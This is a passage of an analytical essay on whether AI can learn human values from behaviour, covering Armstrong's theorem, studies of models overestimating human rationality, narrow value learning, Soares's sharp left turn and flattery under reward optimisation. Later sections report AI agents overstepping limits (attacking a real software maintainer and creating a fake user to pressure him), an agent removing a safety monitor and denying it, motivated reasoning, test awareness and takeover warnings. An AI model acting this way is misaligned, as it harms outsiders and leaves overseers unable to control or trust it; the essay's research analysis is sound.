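In the pessimistic case, biases and preferences are too tangled for a few examples to separate. Armstrong thinks the bias towards irrelevant numbers is formally very close to a taste and quite unlike hindsight bias or racial bias. A system that started from the wrong idea of a preference would treat a psychology paper as one more human action to predict rather than as information about values. He argues that making the system more intelligent wouldn't help, because the boundary between biases and preferences isn't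 sharply defined.

Some critics think the theorem proves too much, because physicists also face rival explanations that fit the same data, and nobody concludes that physics is impossible. Armstrong responds in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* with the example of a theory that tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Believing this theory makes no practical difference, because its predictions are the same. Two accounts of a person's values can also make the same predictions, but an AI system may act very differently depending on which one it uses. A commenter gave the example of a system that decides people drink coffee by mistake and would rather not. By similar reasoning, it might decide that people want heroin and avoid it by mistake, since anyone who tried it would then behave as if they wanted more.

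Armstrong's response seems right to me as far as it goes, but the critics have a further point.

If people act by planning how to get what they want, the shortest description of their behaviour might include those plans and wants, though neither side has proved its case.

People also express regret and give reasons, which may show where their choices differ from their values. A commenter on Armstrong's 2020 essay proposed comparing what people do with what they approve of. A person's real preferences should influence both, while many biases affect the two differently. For example, people discount the future more heavily in their choices than in what they say they prefer.

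Suppose that people who value salad regret 60% of the cakes they eat, and people who value cake regret 15%. One expression of regret would then multiply the odds that the woman values salad by four, which makes it much better evidence than observing another lunch. But the two percentages are themselves a human model, because nobody could measure them without first knowing which people value salad. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that the order of questions can change the values people report. Regret therefore helps only if we assume that people's considered statements are fairly reliable. Most people would accept that assumption about cake, but perhaps not about a smoker in denial.

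Examining how a person reasons might also help reveal their values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and matches Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and be judging her chances by her cards. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and be judging her chances by how confident he looks. She acts the same way in both cases, but the steps in her reasoning differ. An observer could use those steps to tell which goal she has, if they knew what each step in her brain represented.

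### Whether language models have learned people's assumptions

Language models may have an advantage over older systems because their training text records both what people do and how others interpret it. For example, a friend might write that a would-be pianist doesn't really want to spend his evenings on his phone. To predict such text, a model has to learn how people distinguish what someone wants from what he does by mistake.

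The theorem doesn't rule this out. Developers would still have to add the assumption that the system should interpret people as people interpret each other, but that assumption is far shorter than a list of human biases. The approach can succeed only if models have learned these interpretations and the interpretations are good enough to rely on.

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on two tasks. The first used 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people, that offered a choice between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. The researchers asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to predict what people would choose. They compared the predictions with people's real choices and with expected value, the average payout of a gamble, which a purely rational gambler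 would maximise.

When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o reason step by step to predict people's choices, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the choices that maximise expected value. People's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with those value-maximising choices. Reasoning raised the correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and people's real choices from 0.48 to 0.61, but it brought the predictions much closer to perfect rationality than to human behaviour. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

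The second task was the reverse, inferring preferences from choices. The models compared 47 decisions by how strongly each suggested that someone liked an item. For instance, choosing one sweet over two others suggests a stronger liking than taking the only sweet on offer. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's rankings at 0.97 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.65 without it. A much smaller model, Llama 3 8B, reached 0.66 with reasoning. When the items were electric shocks, GPT-4o reached 0.87.

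These results are good evidence that capability methods teach models to interpret simple choices as people do, but weaker evidence that those interpretations are correct. People tend to assume that others act rationally, and their own rankings correlated at 0.98 with the predictions of rational models. A system that makes the same assumption will make the same errors, and might well infer that the woman with the late paper doesn't care about it. The experiment also had no independent record of what the choosers valued, and choices between sweets leave little room for temptation or regret. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such abstract tasks may not represent real life.

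Later studies mostly agree that models overestimate human rationality. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) used a game where players try to guess a fraction of the average of everyone's numbers. A player who expects the others to be perfectly logical will often guess too low. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, models including ChatGPT and Claude overestimated their opponents, whether first-year students or experienced scientists, and often lost by playing "too smart".

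Models that stand in for people show a similar tendency. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports that models repeating experiments from operations management reproduced the direction of many human biases but appeared more rational on average. In one forecasting task, where the ideal response to random fluctuations was 0, people's response was 0.59 and every model reacted less. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models choose whatever maximises expected gains when given no other instructions.

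Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that as models became larger or more advanced, their answers became more human-like on tasks about preferences and often more rational on tasks about beliefs. However, these results concern the models' own choices, and a model that chooses rationally could still correctly predict people's irrational choices.

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested preference inference more directly. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. This gives no reason to think people like Tenits better, since 28 is more money. Yet every GPT-4o response that the researchers reviewed inferred a preference for Tenits, and both models then favoured the currency people had chosen. The prompt also mentioned that people "tend to treat them differently",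 which may have encouraged the mistake, and both models are now old. Still, the error is basic, because the models treated the choice as evidence of a preference for the currency when the larger amount was enough to explain it.

Newer models can also make human-looking choices for different reasons. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choices between standard and premium products. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat and others as a practical errand. Like people, every model chose the premium product more often when the purchase was presented as a treat. According to a leading theory of human choice, people do this because they care less about price and more about quality when buying a treat.

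The researchers tested that explanation on ten of the models by varying price and quality separately. Both changes matched the theory in only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt type. Both went in the opposite direction in 12%, and only one matched in the rest. Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably produced the human pattern. Sun and colleagues compared the models with a theory and earlier findings about people, and did not give the same 140,000 questions to human shoppers, so the size of the gap between the models and people is uncertain. The models' product choices alone would not have revealed this gap.

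## The view that learning people's immediate aims is enough

Defenders of narrow value learning think a system can give people a great deal of help by learning what they are trying to do now. People correct it when it goes wrong, and they decide the larger questions about their values themselves. For example, when the patient first needs a cardiologist, her assistant could ask whether she would wait longer for one who explains things. Her answer would be enough for the assistant to make the booking, even if it had never worked out what her past choices meant.

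If learning people's immediate aims is enough, capability methods need to teach AI much less about human values. A system would not have to infer what a person wants in situations she has never considered, so the ambiguity of her behaviour would matter only where it made her immediate aims unclear. Christiano defends this view in his essay on Arbital, arguing that AI safety researchers have been too quick to dismiss narrow learning.

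### Three ways narrow learning could go further

Suppose a town council owns a disused railway yard and has to decide how to use the land over the next thirty years. Some councillors want cheap homes there, others want a park, and most haven't made up their minds. An assistant that attempted ambitious value learning would have to work out what the town ultimately wants from its land.

A narrower assistant could start with aims the council has regardless of what it later decides. Christiano calls these instrumental goals, and his examples include staying in effective control of one's AI systems, gaining resources, and better understanding what one wants. For the council, this might mean testing the soil for pollution, applying for a grant that covers either use, and renting the yard out on one-year leases instead of selling it. The assistant could use its full abilities on these tasks without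 taking a side on homes or parks. Christiano thinks such a system would not necessarily fall far behind its competitors, and its users would still control the resources it gained.

The assistant could also improve the council's deliberation. Suppose a councillor counts 150 homes twice because they appear in two tables, and concludes that the yard will meet the town's housing target. She wants her figures to be right, so the assistant can correct the mistake without knowing how much she cares about housing. Christiano presumes that errors in deliberation generally work against what the person is trying to do at that moment. He would combine such corrections with plenty of time, a large community of advisers and automated tools. The council could then reach a considered judgement that isn't in any record of its past votes.

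Some apparent errors are harder to classify. Councillors may give more weight to residents who speak at public meetings than to those who fill in a questionnaire. That could be a bias towards vivid testimony, or a considered belief that people who turn up have more at stake. An assistant that "corrected" it might be overruling one of their values. Helping people deliberate therefore still requires a model of humans, although the assistant can at least ask the councillors what they meant.

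Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest a model of people called resource rationality. It assumes that many errors result from sensible shortcuts by people with limited time, memory and attention. Habits, for example, let people act without planning when they are in a hurry. A system with this model gives more weight to choices people made after longer thought. Tan and colleagues think Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem may not apply to the model, because it restricts the kinds of error a system can attribute to people. The model suits the double-counting councillor better than the smoker in denial, who may have thought about his habit for years.

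Christiano's remaining suggestion is bootstrapping, in which people use an AI's help with small tasks to make better large plans. The assistant might summarise 3,000 letters from residents, forecast traffic under different layouts and draft a lease. The councillors can state the aim of each task and review the result. With enough such help, they might produce a thirty-year plan that none of them could have written alone, and they would still choose between homes and a park themselves.

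Small mistakes can add up, though. Suppose the plan depends on 50 such tasks, each with an independent 2% chance of containing a slant that nobody notices. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. One slanted traffic forecast may do little harm, but if the slants tend to point the same way, perhaps because training favoured plans that sound decisive, the council could approve every step and end up with a plan it would have rejected at the start.

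### Feedback when circumstances change

Shah asks for less than Christiano does, since his definition in *What is narrow value learning?* requires a system to behave well only within its own domain. Such a system could still exceed human skill, because it can learn from people's judgements of its behaviour, and people can often judge work they couldn't do themselves. For example, a councillor who couldn't design a drainage system can see that the town square no longer floods.

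The drawback is that people have to keep correcting the system. Shah considers a system that acts on its own for centuries. People's immediate aims will change over that time, so a system that learned them once would drift away from what people want without continued feedback. The council's assistant might learn in its first year to protect car parking, and fifteen years later the councillors would have to tell it that few residents still drive. Christiano also expects systems to keep gathering data and questioning their users as the ways people work with AI change.

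Feedback helps only if the system allows it. A system that maximises its current estimate of what people want has a reason to disable the part that learns, because a later correction would make it pursue something else. Developers could penalise tampering by more than the system could possibly gain from it, or make the system unsure of its estimate so that it benefits from learning more. The penalty works only if the system also counts subtle interference as tampering, such as writing reassuring reports that keep people from asking questions.

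### Values that people settle by deliberating

Christiano and Shah both doubt that a system could avoid this dependence on people by searching harder for their true values. Christiano thinks there is unlikely to be a unified notion of "what I want" in many cases where people are uncertain or inconsistent. If he is right, and if people also lack criteria for new situations, as Shah argues, the council may have no hidden preference about the yard for a better predictor to uncover, because the councillors partly create their preference as they debate.

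Tan and colleagues describe preference as a "thin" concept, because it records that one option is better than another but not why. Values such as beauty, health and humour are "thick" concepts, which both describe and evaluate a thing. In their account, people construct preferences from these values by evaluating the options on each value separately, weighing the results against each other where they can, and then deciding.

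Suppose the councillors rate cheap homes at 8 out of 10 for affordability and 2 for wildlife, and rate a park at 3 and 9. If affordability has weight w and wildlife has weight 1 − w, the totals are

homes: 8w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 6w

park: 3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w

Homes come out ahead only if the weight w is more than 7/12, or about 0.58. Even if an assistant predicts all four ratings perfectly, there may be no w for it to discover if the councillors have never had to trade affordable homes against wildlife. They set the weight by deliberating, and they might settle on different weights in two equally fair debates.

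Some choices may not fit on a single scale even after a debate. Tan and colleagues describe someone who can stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. A function that gives every option one number cannot represent this, since either one option gets a higher number or both get the same. They conclude that learning such a function suits only narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh their values on one scale. A general-purpose assistant, they argue, should instead meet standards for a good assistant that are negotiated by the people with a stake in it.

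That proposal brings back some of the difficulty, because a good assistant has to know when to advise, when to ask and when not to interfere. Tan and colleagues think language models may approximate many evaluative concepts because the models have learned how people use the words for them. Their proposal therefore depends partly on the view that systems learn values by predicting people.

People's existing values already settle some unfamiliar questions. The councillors need no debate to reject a layout that would poison the river. Where their values are unsettled, an assistant that helps run the debate can influence the result. If it put the wildlife survey at the top of every briefing, the councillors might choose a lower w and sincerely endorse it afterwards. Their endorsement would not show whether the assistant had helped or steered them. To judge that, they would need a standard of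 fair deliberation, and people also disagree about what counts as fair.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI now takes a similar approach to its own models. On 29 October 2026, it revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. In the company's view, instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that the new guidance explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want.

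The Spec also limits what a model may do with its conclusions. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that warns against following instructions only literally, but also against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will decide as her decision. An assistant that expected the councillors to choose the park after more debate could tell them why, but it should not start cancelling housing contracts. OpenAI therefore asks the model to infer a good deal about people's values but gives it little authority to act on those inferences alone.

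Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have overdetermined answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. This is a serious weakness for non-obvious values, because a model could get every example right without learning when a doubt is worth raising. OpenAI also concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that a week earlier the company had said one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. That agent failed to keep people in control, an aim on which the whole narrow approach depends.

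### Better plans and meaningful control

Christiano grants that narrow learning may not be enough in the long run. A sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than humans can, and people will eventually want to use those plans. Suppose the assistant proposes leaving the yard empty for twelve years, buying farmland across town and moving a school. If the plan's advantages come from steps no human planner would have considered, the councillors can't evaluate it by looking for familiar mistakes. Shah's point that judging is easier than doing helps only a little here. Anyone can see whether a square floods, but the council may not learn for decades whether the plan was good, and it may not yet have the criteria to judge it.

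Control is also harder to define than it looks. Christiano says that systems would need robust versions of concepts like "meaningful control", but would not need to make inferences about cases where people's intuitions conflict. The first may be hard to achieve without the second. If the council kept its legal power to reject any plan but read only the assistant's summaries, and after ten years nobody on its staff could draw up a plan unaided, some councillors would say they were still in control, and others that they had lost it years ago. The assistant could ask them, but their answers would rely on summaries it had written.

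People could also lose control through conflict. In a lecture reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano said an AI system might recruit human allies or set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, he said, ordinary people might not know whether AI, the government or a technology company had caused the problem.

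### Christiano's 2026 warning

All of these proposals assume that developers can train a system to pursue people's immediate aims. In 2019 Christiano was fairly optimistic about this. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he guessed that failure to align AI would make the future about 10% worse in expectation, though he called the figure made up. The evidence he said could change his mind included systems that behave well only to win trust, and systems that exploit knowledge their overseers lack in ways that lead to bad outcomes.

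By November 2026 he was far more worried. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the opening of his Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots", and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He told the podcaster Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. His 2019 figure measured something different, the value lost over the whole future.

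Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Christiano and his host, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, were concerned because reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped to invent, rewards a system for getting a high score and does not teach it to really help people. They said that systems are learning to game the scoring as they become more complex.

Christiano's example was a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Claude posted malicious code to GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the human who maintained the code became an obstacle, the agent created a fake user to persuade them that the request was reasonable. A maintainer obviously wants to keep malicious code out of a project, so the agent did not need to infer anything subtle to respect that value.

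A single incident can't show how often such failures happen, and Christiano's probabilities are one expert's judgement. But the problem he describes would also weaken the feedback that narrow learning relies on. Gibbs reports him saying that AI systems can become aware of a test and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator wants. If the council's assistant did the same, each correction might teach it what to show the councillors instead of what they want.

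The plan Christiano described to Patel still has the narrower goal of building AI that does what people ask in the way they mean it. He expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, along with fixes for ways of scoring well without doing the task. However, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves as they improve. With this kind of bootstrapping, people would have to rely on those systems' help before they knew how to make them trustworthy.

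## The view that training corrects mistaken beliefs but not mistaken values

A system can know what people want without acting on it. Yudkowsky relied on this distinction when he told Barnett he had never expected predicting human judgements to be the hard part. In the healthcare example, an assistant could work out that the patient wants a say in her care, then word its messages so that she accepts whichever doctor has an empty slot. It would be using correct beliefs about her to meet the clinic's booking targets.

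Researchers who hold this view expect methods that make AI more capable to keep improving AI systems' knowledge, including their knowledge of human values. They doubt that the same methods will improve the systems' goals, because bad goals, unlike false beliefs, don't necessarily lower a system's score and sometimes raise it.

### Soares's claim

Soares argued in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that "capabilities generalize better than alignment". A skill or value generalises if it still works in situations unlike those in training. He expects that some system will eventually master fields such as physics and psychology well beyond its training, and that its good behaviour will fail at the same time. He calls this a "sharp left turn".

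His main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and humans ended up with a taste for food and sex as a result. Humans later became clever enough to understand reproduction, but they didn't start eating and having sex in order to spread their genes, and they even invented condoms. Their skills carried over to new environments well enough to take them to the Moon, but the link between their desires and reproduction broke.

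Soares explains the difference by comparing capability to a well that systems slide into from many different starting points. He argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and acting effectively, because those lessons rest on a simple logical structure, much as arithmetic does. A system's goals are a "free parameter", and nothing pulls them as strongly towards what developers want. He also thinks growing skill will undo earlier training. For example, developers may have taught a system to let them switch it off, but once it plans well enough, it will work out that being off would stop it from achieving its goals, whatever they are.

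Soares imagines a company whose developers train a system to follow objectives in plain English, to accept removal from a game and to leave a virtual landscape intact. The system also learns to answer moral dilemmas as well as other questions, and the developers conclude that alignment was easy. He thinks this would tell them little, and wrote in advance that success on moral questions is "not much evidence either way" about how hard alignment is.

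This makes his claim difficult to test, as he admits. People have already seen most of the warning signs he expects, so those who doubt him now will probably go on doubting until it is too late. He said he might change his mind if systems passed certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn, but he couldn't say which thresholds.

Commenters on the essay questioned the analogy. One pointed out that developing AI is like evolution in some ways and unlike it in others, and that any solution to alignment would exploit a difference, so the human example can't show which proposals will fail. The same person asked whether raising a child also counts as developing intelligence. Many adults keep values their parents taught them after moving to places their parents never saw, although children start with human brains and AI systems don't. Another commenter noted that evolution selected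 behaviour directly, whereas an AI system can learn a picture of the world and a set of goals separately. This commenter expected that separation to help goals generalise, but not nearly enough to solve the problem.

### Why flawed training still teaches skill

Soares states his conclusion more than he argues for it. Others who share it have since connected it to how developers train language models. They start by observing that a training environment never quite matches what its designers intended. Some labels are wrong, programs contain bugs, and systems find strategies that nobody considered. Training reduces a measure of error called the loss, and the system with the lowest loss is rarely the one the designers imagined.

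Models can gain general skill despite these flaws. If developers meant to have a model memorise weather records but accidentally trained it on Spanish Wikipedia, it would learn little about the weather but a great deal about other things. A model also needs some ingenuity to fool a reasonably good program that checks its answers. General skill lowers the loss on almost any task, so developers can teach it without designing the tasks very precisely.

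Good values lower the loss only where the training signal rewards them. Suppose a system with something like a human conscience has to work through ten million calculus problems. It might spend some of its effort wondering whether this is a good use of its time, and a system that cares only about the next answer would score slightly higher. Similarly, if raters like agreeable answers a little more than sincere ones, a system that was always honest with them would lose points.

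A small bias of this kind can have a large effect. If a reward model scores a flattering answer 0.3 points above a sincere one, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that raters prefer the flattering answer only 57% of the time. Developers then train the language model to raise its score, with a penalty of strength λ for drifting from its starting point. If that training reaches its optimum, the odds of the model giving one answer rather than the other become

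odds before training × exp(score difference ÷ λ).

With λ at 0.1, the odds of flattery rise by a factor of e³, or about 20. A model that started out equally likely to give either answer would end up flattering people 95% of the time.

Developers might not notice that a system has mistaken values, because they can be wrong about how a system with good values would behave. Such a system might annoy them by disagreeing, or object to some of the work. The problem grows as developers rely more on long tasks that let a system choose its own methods, because it is harder to predict which goals will earn the highest score on those tasks.

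On this view, varied training with human feedback will by default produce general skill without dependable values. Several sets of goals fit the training record equally well, so the record doesn't fully determine what a system learns to want, just as it doesn't fully determine what the system infers about people. The claim doesn't depend on honesty working in fewer situations than arithmetic does.

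### Logarithms and flattery

Defenders of this view also think that capable systems tend to repair errors in their skills but not in their values. Suppose a model learned from a quirk in its training data that answers to logarithm problems nearly always begin with a 2. Asked for the base-10 logarithm of 50, which is about 1.699, it writes 2.699, which is the logarithm of 500. If the model is simulating a bridge in a storm, this mistake may crash its code or make the bridge behave absurdly. A capable model trying to make the simulation work will trace the fault to the logarithm and stop relying on its first guess, even if no human points out the error.

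Suppose developers wanted to teach a model niceness, but their raters also rewarded flattery. The model might come to value seeming nice and, when it can, making people depend on it. If it later noticed this desire, it would have no failed calculation as evidence of a mistake, since flattery may be an excellent way to get what it wants. It could judge the desire only by its other desires, so it might drop the flattery, drop the niceness, or merge the two into a trait its developers never considered.

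People treat their own inherited traits in much the same way. Adrenaline helped our ancestors escape predators but makes people do worse in maths exams, so students learn to calm themselves. Contraception defeats the evolutionary function of sex, but few people feel a need to correct that.

Training corrects a false belief only if the belief lowers the score, and many false beliefs about non-obvious values don't, so the contrast between beliefs and values doesn't always hold. An assistant that wrongly believes the patient prefers family medicine will still predict her bookings perfectly. The smoker in denial is a similar case. A system may therefore have both the wrong goals and false beliefs about people's non-obvious values, and training may correct neither.

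Values do get some outside correction, as when users complain about flattery and developers retrain the model. People can provide much of the feedback on values that physical failures provide on bridge designs, but only for faults they can see. A system can also pass a test of values without holding them, by understanding what the testers hope to find, whereas it is hard to do well on difficult mathematics without being good at it.

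### Wanting to have the right values

The best reply to this argument is that a system could want to have the values its trainers meant it to have. If it then discovered its taste for flattery, it would regard that as a fault, just as it does a wrong logarithm. It could ask its developers what they had intended and help them remove the fault. Frankfurt's distinction between what people want and what they "want to want" describes something similar in humans, and models are trained on many accounts of people trying to become better.

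Defenders of the view accept that this is possible, but reply that the wish to have the intended values is itself a value, so developers must first instil it strongly enough to outweigh the system's other desires. Developers would have to do this with the same imperfect training. If raters reward a model for seeming to welcome correction, it may learn to want their approval, and would then "correct" itself towards whatever pleases them.

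The reply is still somewhat persuasive, because instilling one desire precisely should be easier than instilling every human value precisely, and a system that had the desire could help with the rest. Whether developers can instil it precisely enough is an empirical question. OpenAI found that training for beneficial traits improved behaviour in other domains, which gives some reason for hope.

Millidge's argument that alignment generalises further than capabilities contradicts Soares less directly than it seems to, because Millidge's evidence is mostly about how well a system can judge outcomes, while Soares is concerned with what a system tries to bring about. A model could judge outcomes well in unfamiliar situations without using those judgements when it acts. Wentworth hoped that light training would connect a model's judgements to its actions. On the more pessimistic account, current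 training instead teaches a large collection of special cases, so the model's general concept of human values has little influence over what it does.

### Stated values and the advice that follows

If models know about values but don't apply them, making them reason before they respond might help. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) tested this in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* with 4,941 scenarios in which someone asks for advice. The scenarios never name any values, so the model has to notice which values are at stake.

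Each model performed three tasks. It first rated ten broad values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, according to whether advice to this person should encourage them, discourage them or stay neutral. It then wrote a reply straight away. In the third task, it wrote out four steps of reasoning before replying. A separate language model judged which values each reply supported, and the researchers measured how well these matched the model's own ratings. On their scale, 1 is a perfect match. These are the results for the 500 scenarios given to all four models:

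| Model | Immediate reply | Reply after reasoning | Random ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

All four models did better than chance, but none came close to matching its own ratings. Reasoning lowered the match for every model except Gemini. GPT-4o's match fell from 0.451 to 0.422 on the full set of scenarios.

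The researchers also tracked which values GPT-4o raised in its reasoning and then dropped from its reply. It often dropped stimulation, power and achievement, but kept security more often. For instance, if someone is thinking of leaving a steady job to travel, a model's reasoning might include their wish for adventure while its reply covers only savings. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that later training, including human feedback, may favour safe and socially acceptable replies.

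Correcting the reasoning helped little. When other AI agents checked GPT-4o's reasoning against its stated values and revised it, the score rose from 0.432 to 0.444 at best. When they rewrote an immediate reply instead, the score rose from 0.451 to 0.577. The same judging method guided the rewriting and scored the result, which probably exaggerates the improvement. But in blind comparisons, people also preferred the rewritten replies about two thirds of the time.

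The low scores somewhat overstate the problem. The scoring counts a mismatch when a model says advice should encourage a value but its reply doesn't mention that value, and a short reply can't promote everything worthwhile. A good adviser may also decide on reflection that a value she first listed doesn't matter much in a particular case. GPT-4o is an old model, and two of the others are small. The study is stronger evidence that step-by-step reasoning doesn't reliably connect a model's stated values to its replies than that it weakens the connection.

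### A replay of the July 2026 incident

The incident that Christiano described in Toronto is more serious evidence. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network in a hacking exercise. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that even the worst case, the attack on a software project, caused no real-world harm.

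Mythos 5 had described the project's maintainer as simulated, so it might simply have been mistaken about the facts. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation by replaying the incident offline. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications, indicating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model carry on, with another AI system simulating the results of its actions, or asked it about the situation directly.

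After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person, but its behaviour didn't change. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in only three of 25.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

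A direct question also draws attention to harm, which the task doesn't do. In runs where models attacked, their written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems between 11% and 57% of the time, depending on the model. So some of the gap may come from models not considering harm during the task, rather than considering it and disregarding it. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they didn't have the information about training they needed to check this.

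The replay is also evidence against the idea that training corrects mistaken beliefs. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for saying no. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. In 12%, it treated the year 2026 as a sign that the environment was artificial. Every invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In runs with all 16 clarifications, the model also became more likely to give this answer as the task went on, although the evidence didn't support it.

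Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 made such errors more often than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers suspect that training favoured reasoning that reached whatever conclusion let the model finish its task. If they are right, training may have encouraged the false belief. An error about a logarithm can ruin a simulation of a bridge, but falsely believing that a stranger is simulated doesn't lower a model's score when the score depends only on retrieving the data.

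### Newer models

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 other simulated hacking exercises, where attacking outsiders was again out of bounds. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. The rate was 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, and zero for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5.

A low attack rate doesn't always indicate good values. When GPT-5.5 didn't attack, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier. The reasoning of Opus 5 and the newer Claude models was mostly about the limits of the task or the harm an attack would do, which is more encouraging.

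However, the newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much the newer models' values have improved and how much they have become better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra's results are hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89% of runs, it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it might behave differently on a real network.

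Greater capability alone doesn't seem to make models behave worse. In a separate analysis of its cyber tests, UK AISI found that every model sometimes tried to cheat, but the rate didn't clearly rise or fall with capability. It concluded that training techniques accounted for much of the difference between models. This fits the claim that good values depend on what developers specifically train for, but doesn't support Soares's stronger prediction that those values will break down as models become more capable.

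Anthropic ran its own simulation of a different incident involving Mythos 5. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, though still at rates the company found concerning. Whenever they took a harmful action, they had first stated that their environment was simulated. They were right, but Mythos 5 had also said that a real person was simulated.

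## Whether gains on tasks carry over to tests of human values

If methods that make models more capable also teach human values, models that do better at mathematics and programming should also do better on tests of values. Ren, Basart and colleagues checked this across dozens of language models in *Safetywashing* (2024). More capable models did much better on a test of moral knowledge, but they were also more likely to flatter their users.

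### Ranking models by capability

To make the comparison, Ren and colleagues needed a single number for how capable each model was. They took 26 chat models and their scores on 12 tests, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning, and rescaled every test to have an average of 0 and the same spread. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total on which the models differ most:

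capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ to z₁₂ are a model's rescaled scores and w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights. A model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the others, so this one number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. A half-billion-parameter version of Qwen scored −7.56, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. On this measure, called Spearman's rank correlation, 100% means the order is the same, −100% means it is reversed, and 0 means no relation. If two rankings of four models were the same except that two neighbours had swapped places, the correlation would be 80%. For every test, a higher score means safer behaviour.

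| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation, graded by a language model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two answers visitors to a website prefer | 62.1% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm in text-based adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user wants to hear | −66.8% |

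For comparison, a score that accounts for about 71% of the variation in the 12 capability tests has a correlation of about 84% (the square root of 0.71) with a typical test. ETHICS therefore tracked capability about as closely as a typical capability test does.

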